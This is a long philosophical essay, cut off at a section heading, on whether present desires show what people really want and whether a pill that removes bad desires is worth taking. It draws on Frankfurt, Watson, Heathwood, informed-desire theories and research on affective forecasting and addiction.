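# Whether current desires show what a person really wants, and whether bad desires should be removed by a pill

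## What it means to want something, and the argument for a pill

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), the philosopher Chris Heathwood describes a smoker who decides to quit. For the next month the smoker craves cigarettes almost constantly, but all day he also wants not to have one, because he knows that they cause cancer. He holds out, the craving eventually goes, and he is grateful to have lost it. It is ordinary for a person to want something and wish that he did not.

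Such cases raise the questions of how far people's present desires show what they really want, and whether a person who could remove an unwelcome desire with a pill should do so. Philosophers have mostly worked on both questions through imagined cases, while psychologists have studied reward and addiction in the laboratory. Doctors can now prescribe medicines that weaken particular desires, such as appetite, so the pill is no longer wholly imaginary.

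### Desires, and desires about desires

A desire is a state of mind that tends to show itself in what people do, feel and think about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, find the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and notice her mind returning to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential. On the most widely held view, the action-based theory, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Rival theories define desire by pleasure, by the outcome seeming good, or by the way it draws a person's attention.

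Nora's desire is also more specific than the word "tea" suggests. She will probably have what she wants if she drinks a cup soon, but not if she merely owns one, and she might protest if the tea were stale or laced with arsenic. So some people who complain that "I got what I wanted and it was no good" may only have described what they wanted too loosely.

A first-order desire is a desire for something other than a desire, such as Nora's desire for tea. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. The smoker's wish to be free of his craving is second-order, but his desire not to smoke is first-order because it is about smoking, not his own mind. An endorsed desire is one that a person is content to have after thinking about it, as Nora presumably would be with her desire for tea.

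Harry Frankfurt, who made second-order desires a central topic in philosophy, held that the ability to form them makes someone a person. But a second-order desire need not express anything deep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone woken by a drunken reveller who wants to yell at him but also wants not to act on that urge, only because the reveller might throw rocks through the window. Similarly, the smoker may want to lose his craving only because it makes quitting harder.

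Wanting also differs from liking. To want something, in this narrower sense, is to be drawn to get it, and to like it is to enjoy it once one has it. The two usually go together, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, by the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge (2024), reviews evidence that different brain processes produce them. In one set of experiments, researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in reward-related parts of rats' brains. The rats never ate or drank on their own, but when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment, such as licking their lips. When the dopamine system was stimulated instead, rats pursued and consumed food more eagerly without showing any more enjoyment of it.

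A rat's facial expressions are indirect evidence of pleasure, but findings in people are similar. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings of how much they liked sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about getting such rewards.

Heathwood also distinguishes two senses of "want". A person wants something in the behavioural sense if he is disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get it, and in the fuller sense if he finds it genuinely attractive. The smoker got what he most wanted in the behavioural sense at every moment of the month he spent quitting, but he would never care to repeat that month.

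### Utility functions and well-being

Economists and decision theorists often represent all of an agent's preferences with a single utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. Suppose Nora prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Any three descending numbers can represent that order, but not how much more she wants one drink than another. Her choices between gambles can show this. Suppose tea has the value 1 and water the value 0. If Nora is indifferent between a certain cup of coffee and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of tea and a 0.3 chance of water, coffee has the value (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that any set of preferences that meets a few consistency conditions can be represented by numbers of this kind.

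Human desires meet those conditions only roughly. The smoker may prefer a cigarette to no cigarette at eleven in the morning and have the opposite preference at noon. Behaviour is also an unsteady measure of how strong a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person's readiness to act for the good of a child varies with mood and tiredness, although the person does not care about the child any less when sleepy. Ranking outcomes is still a useful idea, partly because the outcomes can include facts about the agent's own mind. An agent can prefer a year without a craving to a year with it, and so can have preferences about taking a pill that removes the craving.

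Whether getting what one wants is good for one is a separate question. According to the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied, and stronger desires count for more. The simplest version adds up the strengths of the satisfied desires and subtracts the strengths of the frustrated ones. If Nora's desire for tea has strength 2 and her desire to catch the early train has strength 5 (in invented units), and she gets the tea but misses the train, her morning scores 2 − 5 = −3. A desire counts as satisfied if the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Other versions are based instead on which whole life the person would most want to lead.

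*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) ranks the desire theory among the leading theories of well-being. Its main rivals are hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and objective theories, which hold that some things, perhaps friendship or knowledge, are good for people whatever their attitude to them. Much of the desire theory's appeal comes from the thought that nobody benefits from things they don't care about and never will. The theory also faces many objections, several of which bear on the case of the pilot who could take a pill instead of becoming an astronaut.

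If the simple version of the theory is true, satisfying a person's present desires is part of what is good for them, so those desires are more than evidence about their good. The desires then give them prudential reasons, which come from a person's own good rather than from morality. If the theory is false, a person can want something wholeheartedly and have no prudential reason to get it.

### Three meanings of "what I really want"

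Someone who says "that isn't what I really want" may mean that she would not enjoy it. She may instead mean that she would not want it if she knew more. Her informed or idealised desires, as philosophers call them, are those she would have if she had full and vivid knowledge and made no errors of reasoning. Or she may mean that she does want it but is not content to want it, so she does not endorse the desire.

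Suppose a committed vegetarian is choosing between beef stew, mushroom pie and lentil soup. She would enjoy the stew most, but knowing exactly how good it tastes would not tempt her, because she objects to killing animals. She wants the pie, and on reflection she is content with wanting the pie and not the stew. She doesn't know that she has recently developed a severe allergy to mushrooms. If she did, she would want the soup. A friend ordering for her could defend any of the three as what she really wanted.

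In *you cannot be mistaken about not wanting to*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala argues that a person can be mistaken about what she will like but not about what she wants. If trying something makes her want it, he argues, the experience has changed her preferences rather than shown that her earlier preference was mistaken. Several readers objected that people misjudge their own motives all the time.

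An experiment described by Robinson and Berridge supports the readers. Cocaine users could press two buttons, one delivering salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. If wanting is judged by behaviour, they did not know what they wanted. The result does not refute Sotala's claim as it applies to conscious desires, or his point that a changed preference is not automatically a corrected one.

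### Four ways a desire can be bad

A desire may rest on a mistake. Heathwood imagines a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become severely allergic to cherries. His mistake is about the pie's effect on him rather than about how to get what he wants, since he wants the pie for its own sake. If he knew about the allergy, he would probably stop wanting the slice.

A desire may instead defeat the person's other aims. The smoker's craving does this even though he knows what cigarettes do. Heathwood thinks the cherry pie may be another example. He suggests that eating it might be good in itself for the man, and bad for him overall only because it would frustrate so many of his other desires, such as to avoid feeling sick and to go on a hike. On that view, the man wants the pie out of ignorance, but eating it harms him only because it conflicts with his other aims. The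 two kinds of badness are still worth separating, since information can correct a mistake but often doesn't reduce a craving.

A third possibility is that a desire is bad because the person who has it rejects it. Derek Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug, after which you would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire would be neither pleasant nor painful unless it went unmet for an hour, when it would become extremely painful, but he would give you ample supplies. The injections would also be neither pleasant nor painful, and you would spend your days as you do now. Although the desire would interfere with almost nothing, Parfit expects that few people would accept. Someone who did might often wish to be without the addiction. But a desire can be bad in this way only if the person has a view about it, and people who live in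 the moment may never form one about any of their desires.

Finally, a desire may harm others. Someone can want to torture kittens without being misinformed, and Heathwood doubts that full and vivid information would always remove such a desire. The desire can also exist without conflicting with the person's other aims or troubling them. Some desire theorists accept that satisfying it would be good for the person, and criticise it only on moral grounds.

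These descriptions can overlap. The smoker's craving defeats his aims, he rejects it, and if he smokes at home it may harm his family.

### The argument for the pill

A desire-removing pill, in its standard form, takes away one chosen desire and changes nothing else. The argument for taking it is short:

1. I have desire D.
2. D is bad: it rests on a mistake, it defeats my other aims, I reject it, or it harms others.
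3. The pill removes D and nothing else.
4. So I have reason to take the pill.

The conclusion is only that there is a reason to remove D, which other reasons might outweigh. The kind of reason depends on what is wrong with D. If D ruins its owner's plans, the owner has a prudential reason to remove it, but if D harms only other people, the reason may be only a moral one. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that the badness of a desire is a reason to remove it, not just a reason to refrain from acting on it.

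Eight cases test different parts of the argument, though none casts doubt on premise 1. A dish that someone has never tasted tests premise 2, because it is unclear whether not knowing a taste counts as a mistake. The addict who wants to stop wanting the drug tests the claim in premise 2 that a desire is bad if its owner rejects it. The man who wishes he were not attracted to men tests the same claim, but his rejection of the desire may be the mistake. The taste for sugar raises the question of whether a desire's evolutionary origin matters to premise 2.

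The two real treatments put premise 3 in doubt. Semaglutide, a medicine for diabetes and obesity, weakens appetite. *GLP-1 Analogues in the Neurobiology of Addiction*, a review of the class of medicines it belongs to, reports that they also reduce the effort animals will make to get addictive drugs, so a patient who hoped to lose one desire might lose others too. Drugs that suppress sexual desire to prevent abuse raise the same difficulty. They also test premise 2, because the desire in this case is bad because of the harm to others.

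The remaining cases concern the step from the premises to the conclusion. Gandhi's pill would give him a desire to kill, and the question is whether to judge the change by the desires he has before taking it or by those he would have afterwards. The philosopher Dale Dorsey invented the pilot, Faith, and *Hidden Desires*, a defence of the desire-satisfaction theory, discusses her case. She has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can sit the final tests, or she can take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a highly regarded pilot on Earth. Nothing in the description makes her ambition bad in any of the four ways, so her case tests whether the prospect of having more of her desires satisfied could give her a reason to take the pill even where premise 2 is false.

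## Wanting a dish one has never tasted

A man has never eaten sushi and does not want to, because he expects raw fish to be slimy and unpleasant. A friend talks him into trying a piece, and he loves it and starts eating sushi every week. It would be natural for him to say that he had been wrong about not wanting it. Kelly, by contrast, cannot stop thinking about a pickle milkshake, which she has never tasted and would find disgusting.

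Neither Kelly nor the man is wrong about the ingredients. They lack knowledge of a taste, and someone who lacks that is not obviously mistaken about what he wants. He may not have acquired the desire yet. So although Kelly's craving and the man's reluctance both seem to rest on a mistake, it is not clear that they are bad in the sense that premise 2 of the argument for the pill requires.

### Was the man wrong about what he wanted?

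Sotala thinks the man was wrong only about whether he would like sushi, and that eating it changed what he wanted. Sotala was responding to an argument about wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. The argument is that the many people who say they would not want to spend their lives that way may be mistaken, because they would want the stimulation to continue once it began. Sotala replies that stimulation need not make them want more of it, since wanting and liking can occur separately. An engineer could wire a person to enjoy every minute and still want it to stop, or to enjoy it and not care either way. Whether the person wants to go on depends on how the engineer wired them, so it is poor evidence of what they wanted beforehand.

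He then imagines "anti-wireheading". Someone rewires a woman's brain so that she is always in excruciating pain and clings to that state. If the pain stopped, she would compulsively try to get it back. She now prefers to stay as she is, but hardly anyone would conclude that she was wrong not to want the operation before she had it.

The example is a good reason to reject the principle that people really want whatever they would want after getting it. It does not show that the man was right about sushi, because he refused it on the false expectation that he would dislike it. Someone who refuses wireheading usually expects it to feel wonderful and expects to want more of it. Those expectations may be accurate, and he refuses anyway, perhaps because he cares about things other than how he feels. If he tried it and found it as pleasant as he had predicted, he would have learned nothing that counted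 against his refusal.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a simpler mistake of the same kind. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who gave him box A would not be helping him, because Fred wanted the box only as a means to the diamond. If the man refuses sushi only to avoid food he dislikes, he is in Fred's position. His desire to eat things he enjoys stays the same, and the first mouthful corrects his belief that he would dislike sushi.

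Another man might find the idea of eating raw fish repellent in itself. A friend who knows his tastes assures him that he would love it, and he believes her but still doesn't want any. He has no false belief about the taste to correct. If he later swallows a piece by accident and comes to love it, Sotala's description seems right: the fish changed his desire. So whether a refusal was mistaken depends on the reason for it. A rough test is whether believable testimony about the taste would have changed the person's mind. By this test, the vegetarian who turned down the beef stew was not mistaken, even if one forced mouthful would have left her unable to resist it.

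### How well people predict what they will enjoy

If false expectations make some desires mistaken, it matters how common those expectations are. *Miswanting* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2000) gave the problem its name. To miswant something is to want it in the mistaken belief that getting it will make one happy.

People can usually predict whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they tend to overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of a new car. A buyer who expects months of pleasure and gets much less might have done better to spend the money on something else. One cause of these overestimates that Wilson and Gilbert identify is that people expect to think about the event more than they actually do once it has happened.

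People may also imagine the wrong moment. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review of this research, sighted people judging how happy a blind person is tend to imagine becoming blind rather than being blind. The man who refuses sushi may be making a similar mistake if he pictures the shock of the first cold mouthful instead of an ordinary dinner a year later.

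Some experiments have tested how well people predict changes in their taste for food. Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, asked volunteers to predict how their liking for yogurt, ice cream or a piece of music would change if they had it every day for a week. The predicted changes had little or no correlation with the actual changes. *Self-prediction of hedonic trajectories for repeated use of body products and foods* (2006) describes a follow-up in which 20 students and 20 of their parents used two unfamiliar foods and two unfamiliar body products for eight days. On the first day, they rated each product and predicted how much they would like it at the end. They generally expected their first reactions to last and underestimated how much their preferences would change. The parents did no better than the students, despite having 20 to 39 more years of experience of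 their own changing tastes. The sample was small, but the task closely resembles the sushi case.

Predictions about familiar food look better, at least on average. In *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020) asked 73 adults to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much they would enjoy their meals over the next two weeks. The participants then rated each meal on a smartphone right after eating it, for a total of 2,898 ratings. The average prediction was 79.9 and the average rating was 80.8. Thirty people overestimated their enjoyment and 43 underestimated it.

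Villinger and colleagues also report that the typical participant's forecast was wrong by about 16 points, and conclude that people make biased forecasts even about familiar experiences. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it compares a single forecast for the whole fortnight with each separate meal. A woman who predicted her average exactly would still have been counted as wrong whenever a meal was better or worse than usual.

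Other research also suggests that the early findings were too gloomy. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* describes overestimation as a robust finding, but adds that later studies have identified problems with the methods behind it. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 people predict each evening how they would feel the next day, then asked them nine times during that day how they felt. The participants' forecasts of positive feelings were only two to three points too high out of 100. They also tended to feel better than usual on the days when they had expected to, but only by about three points for every ten extra points they had forecast.

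People therefore seem fairly good at predicting how much they will enjoy ordinary meals and days, but much worse at predicting how they will come to feel about something new. Kelly and the man who refuses sushi are both making the second kind of prediction.

### What a person would want with full knowledge

Many philosophers have responded to mistaken desires by changing which desires count toward a person's good. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) observed that defenders of the desire theory by then seemed to agree that a person's good depends on what he would want if suitably informed, not on what he actually wants. On such a theory, the milkshake is not good for Kelly, because she would not want it if she knew what it was like.

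The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a way to test desires one at a time, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Kelly would first collect the facts relevant to her craving. She would then repeatedly bring them to mind, as vividly as possible, when they could make a difference, such as whenever she thought of the milkshake. She would need the repetition because a craving can be a habit of mind that a single reminder doesn't break. Nobody could coax her, praise her or appeal to authority, so any change would be due to the facts alone. Brandt considered a desire irrational if it would disappear under this process, and rational if it would survive.

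One difficulty with the test is that picturing something vividly can destroy a desire that involves no mistake. Some raw fish contains parasitic worms, which proper freezing kills. A sushi lover who knew this and pictured the worms in detail before every meal might well lose his appetite for sushi, although he had never been wrong about the risk. Tastes are also hard to convey in words. To bring the taste of sushi vividly to mind, the man who refuses it would probably have to eat some, and eating it might change his desire in the way Sotala describes, so the test could alter the desire it was supposed to measure.

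Peter Railton instead asked what a fully informed version of a person, who makes no errors of reasoning, would want the actual person to want. This is not always what the informed self would want for himself. A fully informed version of our man already knows how sushi tastes, so he has no reason to try it out of curiosity, but he might want his ignorant self to try some.

In one of Railton's examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard for him to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids instead. The informed Lonnie acts as an adviser who cares about the actual Lonnie's interests and knows more about his condition than he does.

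Yudkowsky, writing about what a very powerful AI should aim at, gave a similar role to a person's "extrapolated volition". This is roughly what the person would wish if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wished to be.

### Which informed self?

These proposals work best if each person has exactly one informed self, but the philosopher David Sobel argued that there may be no such self. To judge which life would be best for her, an informed Kelly would have to know what each possible life was like from the inside, and she could not have all of that knowledge at once. For example, someone raised in an Amish community may be content partly because she does not know what other lives offer, and a person who has sampled those lives cannot experience that contentment. Kelly could perhaps forget each life before sampling the next, but to compare them she would have to either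 remember them all at once, which brings back the original problem, or judge lives she can't remember.

The order in which people learn things could also affect what they want. If a man's first piece of sushi is warm and stale, he may never enjoy raw fish again, even if his second piece is excellent. If he eats the excellent piece first, the stale one may not put him off. He has eaten the same two pieces in both cases, so we could not tell from a list of his experiences which set of desires counts as informed.

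The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same worry with higher stakes. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad reasoning but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to her. If being fully informed means having read everything, her informed self is an egoist. She would call the change brainwashing now and insight afterwards, and there may be no further fact about the book that settles which description is correct.

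Connie Rosati, another philosopher, doubted that a fully informed self would have the right sort of authority even if there were only one such self. To absorb every fact and imagine every life from the inside, a person would need abilities, and probably a temperament, very different from Kelly's. Kelly might reasonably ask why this stranger's preferences should settle what is good for her. Carlsmith imagines an extreme case, an informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being urges him to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, whose value he cannot understand, instead of happy puppies. He isn't sure that choosing the puppies would be a mistake.

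Carlsmith argues that people can also be undecided or mistaken about which informed self to trust, so the choice can't simply be left to them. Asking which one they would trust if they were better informed is circular, and almost any process can lead people to approve of it. A successful brainwasher could make his victim grateful for the treatment, much as the woman in Sotala's example clings to her pain. Carlsmith concludes that people can choose how far to defer to their imagined informed selves, but that none of those selves has final authority.

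These are serious objections to defining a person's good by what an informed self would want, but they matter much less when Kelly is deciding what to drink. Every informed version of her that is still recognisably Kelly would know that she finds pickle milkshakes disgusting, whatever order she learned things in. Yudkowsky calls the difficulty of explaining an informed desire to the person as she is now "distance", which is short if she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. He thinks that someone helping a friend should usually stop where the friend would no longer readily agree, because people are unreliable judges of what others would want and are too inclined to interfere for others' good. Under that rule, someone helping the man may persuade him to try sushi but may not hide it in his dinner.

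### Doing without an informed self

Some desire theorists think an informed self was never needed. Murphy defends the simple theory, on which actual desires count, and sees no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. Heathwood (2005) explains in *The Problem of Defective Desires* how such a theory can still imply that some desires are bad for people to satisfy.

Heathwood imagines being thirsty beside a river that, unknown to him, is polluted. If he drinks, he will be sick. Critics of the simple theory take this as proof that actual desires cannot determine what is good for him. Heathwood replies, as with the cherry pie, that the drink is good in itself and bad only because of what follows. He argues that the few minutes after he drinks, before he feels ill, go better than the same minutes would if he stayed thirsty.

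The sickness can outweigh that benefit. Suppose, for example, that the thirst has strength 5, and that being sick would frustrate his desires to be comfortable, to work and to see friends, which have strengths 6, 4 and 3. Drinking scores 5 − 6 − 4 − 3 = −8. Staying thirsty scores −5, so it is better for him not to drink. We can calculate this without asking what he would want if he knew about the pollution. He needs that information to choose well, but it does not determine what is good for him.

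The same reasoning covers people who already have all the relevant facts. A man who puts off the dentist may know that he will regret it, so more information won't remove his reluctance. Heathwood's theory still implies that avoiding the dentist is bad for him overall, because toothache and trouble eating would frustrate more of his desires than the drilling would.

Kelly's milkshake raises a further problem because the drink itself disappoints her, not only its consequences. In the nineteenth century Henry Sidgwick noted that people often stop wanting things as soon as they get them, and he proposed counting only informed desires. Heathwood instead requires that a person still want the thing while she is getting it. If Kelly's craving disappears at the first mouthful, her desire was never satisfied in the relevant sense, and the milkshake did her no good. It probably did her some harm, because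 she now has a strong desire to get rid of the taste. But if she enjoyed it after all, Heathwood would say it was good for her, however foolish the craving had looked.

The two approaches seem to differ most if the man never tries sushi. An informed-desire theory may imply that he is missing something good for him, because he would want sushi if he knew how it tasted. On Heathwood's theory, going without sushi frustrates none of his actual desires. Heathwood can still say that trying it might give him new desires that he could then satisfy.

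He discusses a similar case, in which he likes mashed potatoes and background music while his twin likes fine cooking and Mozart. If their desires are equally strong and equally well satisfied, he sees no reason to think that either twin is better off. The twin with refined tastes would have an advantage if his desires were stronger, or if mashed potatoes eventually became boring. But someone who will never be able to afford fine dinners is probably better off continuing to like potatoes. By the same reasoning, a man who lives far from any decent sushi may lose nothing by refusing it. It is harder to say whether people have reason to acquire desires just because they could satisfy them, a question that the case of the pilot raises more sharply.

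Heathwood's account of harmful desires seems to me simpler for cases like the river, because it avoids choosing among informed selves. But this does not establish the simple theory behind the account, which Heathwood himself thinks is probably false because it counts desires about remote events that never affect the person's life.

### What to do about the pickle milkshake

The obvious remedy is to tell Kelly she would hate it. If she wants the milkshake only because she expects it to taste good, telling her may be enough. She would do well to listen to someone who has tried one. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) reports an experiment in which 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others saw only a report of how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. The other woman's report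 halved the error in the predictions, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Gilbert found the same advantage when 88 students predicted how they would react to being judged by a peer.

The participants still believed that information about the event itself would be the better guide. Kelly may likewise trust her own imagination over a stranger's verdict. She would have some reason to, because the women in the experiment were students advising other students, and people's tastes in milkshakes may vary more than those students' tastes in men did.

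A desire-removing pill seems excessive if telling Kelly in a sentence that she would hate pickle milkshakes would end her craving. The pill would also leave her believing that they are delicious, and that belief might soon bring the craving back. The pill makes more sense if she accepts that she would hate the drink and keeps craving it anyway. She then has an unwelcome craving, like the smoker's, that no longer comes from ignorance, and whether to remove it depends on how much it bothers her.

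Changing her sense of taste would also solve the problem, by making her enjoy what she already wants. It would give her a new pleasure, whereas the pill would only end an annoyance. But a change large enough to make pickles and ice cream delicious together might spoil other foods. It is also unclear why her tastes should be adjusted to fit a passing craving and not the other way round. A less drastic option is to find out what attracts her. If she wants something cold, sour and salty, a salted yogurt drink might satisfy her without altering her desires or her sense of taste.

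Or she could drink the milkshake. She would lose the price of the drink and have an unpleasant mouthful, but she would get the vivid information that no description could give her. She would also keep control of the decision and learn something about how far to trust her cravings. One sip might not settle the matter for good, since people are bad at predicting changes in their own tastes, but it would probably show her whether she wants the drink that afternoon. When the drink is harmless, this seems to me the best remedy if telling her doesn't work. It would be terrible advice at the polluted river, and worse for someone curious about wireheading, because a single trial might leave him unable to want anything else.

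## The addict who wants to stop wanting the drug

Mimi is addicted to heroin and hates wanting it. She goes through rehabilitation, stays off the drug for a while and then craves it again. Kelly would probably lose her craving for a pickle milkshake after one sip, but Mimi has taken heroin hundreds of times and knows exactly what it is like, so telling her something new cannot stop her from wanting it.

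The case for giving Mimi a desire-removing pill seems about as strong as such a case can be, because her craving defeats her other aims and she also rejects it. It is less clear how much her rejection adds to the case. If heroin were free, did no harm to her health and left her as interested in her work as before, she might mind the craving much less, which would suggest that she rejected it only because of its effects on the rest of her life. Or she might still hate it, like the people who would turn down Parfit's harmless but addictive injections. Harry Frankfurt thought that such rejection matters in itself, because it determines which of a person's desires are really her own.

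### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt (1971, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) describes three addicts with the same physical dependence on a drug. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. He tries everything he can think of to resist, and he always fails.

Frankfurt calls this kind of desire a second-order volition, which is a desire for a particular desire to lead one to act. Merely wanting to have a desire is not enough. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug in order to understand them, without any wish to take it. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, and he might sensibly lock the drug away in case he gets the craving.

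The addict whom Frankfurt calls a wanton may also be torn between taking the drug and refraining, and he may plan cleverly how to get his next dose. But he doesn't care which desire he ends up acting on. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks adults can be wantons to varying degrees. The willing addict, by contrast, is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to bring it back.

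According to Frankfurt, when the unwilling addict forms his second-order volition, he identifies with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the desire for the drug. Both desires are literally his, but he has made the desire to refrain more truly his own. Frankfurt uses this to explain how the addict can say he took the drug against his will, even though only his own desire moved him. The willing addict can't make that complaint. His addiction would move him whatever he thought of it, but he wants it to move him, so Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will and may be morally responsible for it.

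Frankfurt did not discuss a pill, but his addicts would probably respond to one differently from one another. The unwilling addict would take it at once, and the willing addict would refuse. The wanton might take it to save money, or refuse it an hour later because the craving had returned. Only the unwilling addict rejects his desire for the drug, and this gives him a reason to take the pill. The willing addict may have other reasons to take it, such as the risk that the drug could kill him.

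### Why a second-order desire should count for more

Watson asked what gives the second-order desire its authority. Mimi wants heroin and also wants not to want it, but both are desires and differ only in what they are about. Watson argued that adding the second to the conflict just adds another competing desire, without giving any of them special authority. Mimi could even be a wanton about her second-order desires, with no preference about which of them wins.

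She might reply that she is glad to want to be free of the craving. But that is a third-order desire, and Watson's question applies to it too. If every desire needs the support of a higher one, the series never ends. Frankfurt saw this danger in 1971 and answered that a person can commit himself to a first-order desire so decisively that no further question arises. A man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work need not check whether he also wants to want that.

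Watson found this answer arbitrary. If a decisive commitment is only a refusal to consider higher desires, it does not explain why the person is entitled to stop there. If it is something more, the commitment explains what makes a desire his own without a hierarchy of desires. A person can commit himself to giving up heroin without first forming a desire about his desires.

Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. He describes a woman with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in doing it. A person's values are, roughly, the aims and principles that he would put forward in a calm and honest moment as part of a good life. On this account, Mimi starts by asking what is worth doing, not by inspecting her desires. She concludes that looking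 after her children is more important than taking heroin. That gives her a reason to stay off the drug, and for the same reason she wishes that the craving would not move her to take it.

Watson also notes that an unsatisfied craving is unpleasant, so a desire can give people a reason to act even if they see no value in its object. But this is only a reason to get rid of the desire, which people can do by satisfying it or by other means, such as tranquillisers or cold showers. Another dose would rid Mimi of her craving for a few hours, and the pill would do so for good. Hunger is different, because many people value having the appetite as well as satisfying it. They might be sorry to live on tasteless capsules that kept them well fed and never hungry.

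One problem for Watson is that, as he admits, some desires temporarily colour a person's judgement. During a craving, Mimi may sincerely think that one more dose is worth it, though she thought otherwise that morning and will again tomorrow. So Watson relies on what people would say in a cool moment. Another problem is that a person can stand by a choice without thinking it best. A willing addict might agree that heroin is ruining a good life and still not want to change.

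### Frankfurt's later reply

Frankfurt returned to the regress in essays of 1987 and 1992. He compared a decisive commitment to the end of a calculation. Someone who adds a column of figures may check her answer once or twice and then stop, because she is confident that she would get the same result again. She could keep checking forever, but her decision to stop isn't arbitrary. Mimi may likewise ask herself whether she really wants to be free of the craving, get the same answer each time and stop asking.

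He called the state she reaches wholeheartedness, and in the later essay he explained it as a kind of satisfaction. Mimi is wholehearted if she is not restless about her stand against heroin and has no inclination to change that stand, even if she still craves the drug. Her satisfaction is not a further desire, so there is no need to ask whether she endorses it too.

This does seem to stop the regress, but it is a weaker answer to Watson's question about authority, because wholeheartedness shows which desires a person stands behind without showing that she is right to do so. Mimi might have stopped feeling restless because she had thought the matter through, or because she was exhausted or had been living with a skilful brainwasher. The woman Sotala imagines clinging to her pain could be wholehearted about it, and so could the willing addict. Watson raised a related worry about the citizens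 of *Brave New World*, who might have exactly the second-order volitions their rulers want.

Many addicts may not be wholehearted about either quitting or continuing. Someone who enters a clinic on Monday and resents it by Thursday has not settled what she wants. Frankfurt thought that a person whose second-order desires conflict may have no second-order volition until she resolves the conflict.

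### Whether conscious aims may overrule the rest of the mind

Some people doubt that addicts like Mimi want to stop. *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), which Scott Alexander wrote under the name Yvain, quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. The man gets some pity if he says he was a fool, but horrified looks if he says he prefers whiskey to his family. He can keep drinking either way. Caplan suspects that when people talk about self-control, they often say they want to change because it is the acceptable thing to say.

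Alexander objects that people also fight their urges in private. He had tried methods of overcoming procrastination without telling anyone, and dieters do not usually break their diets as soon as they are alone. A cynic could reply that these people have deceived themselves too, since they are more convincing if they believe what they say. Alexander argues that both sides would then agree that the drinker consciously wants to stop and that something unconscious keeps him drinking, and would disagree only about which of these to call his real preference. He sided with the conscious mind because it is potentially rational, takes account of morality and has experiences.

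The economist Robin Hanson thought people should seek a compromise between the conflicting parts of themselves. He did not claim that their unconscious aims are the real ones. He complained that his opponents favoured a constant internal war.

Alexander replied in 2011 that an urge can't negotiate or keep its side of a bargain. Giving in to one a little may be wise, just as letting a small forest fire burn can prevent a larger one, but fairness is not the reason in either case. He also doubted that urges are preferences at all. On a diet, he might be tempted by a cookie in front of him, but he would have no urge to press a button that teleported a cookie from the shop into his stomach, and he would happily press one that removed the temptation. By contrast, someone who wants peace on earth would not press a button that ended her desire for peace, because that would not bring peace.

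The button that removes the temptation works like a desire-removing pill, and in a calm moment Mimi would surely press it. But the test may be biased towards her reflective side, because in the middle of a craving she might choose the button that delivered heroin. Her craving is also hard to dismiss as a reflex, because addicts pursue drugs with a good deal of intelligence. Robinson and Berridge quote another researcher's observation that addicts have to find money, locate a supplier and negotiate a purchase, often in very difficult conditions. Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) points out that even conscious preferences are not stable or consistent, so what a person appears to want depends on when and how we ask.

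Hanson's advice makes most sense when the urge is for something that has some value. A man who keeps abandoning his work to watch films may need more rest than he admits, and two free evenings a week might do him more good than another vow to keep working. If Mimi takes heroin to dull her grief, she needs some other way to cope with it, and a pill that removed only the craving would leave her grieving. But if her craving has grown out of proportion to anything she gets from heroin, a compromise that let her use it at weekends would do little for her and might keep the craving alive. We need to know something about how addiction works to tell which description fits her.

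### How wanting can outgrow liking

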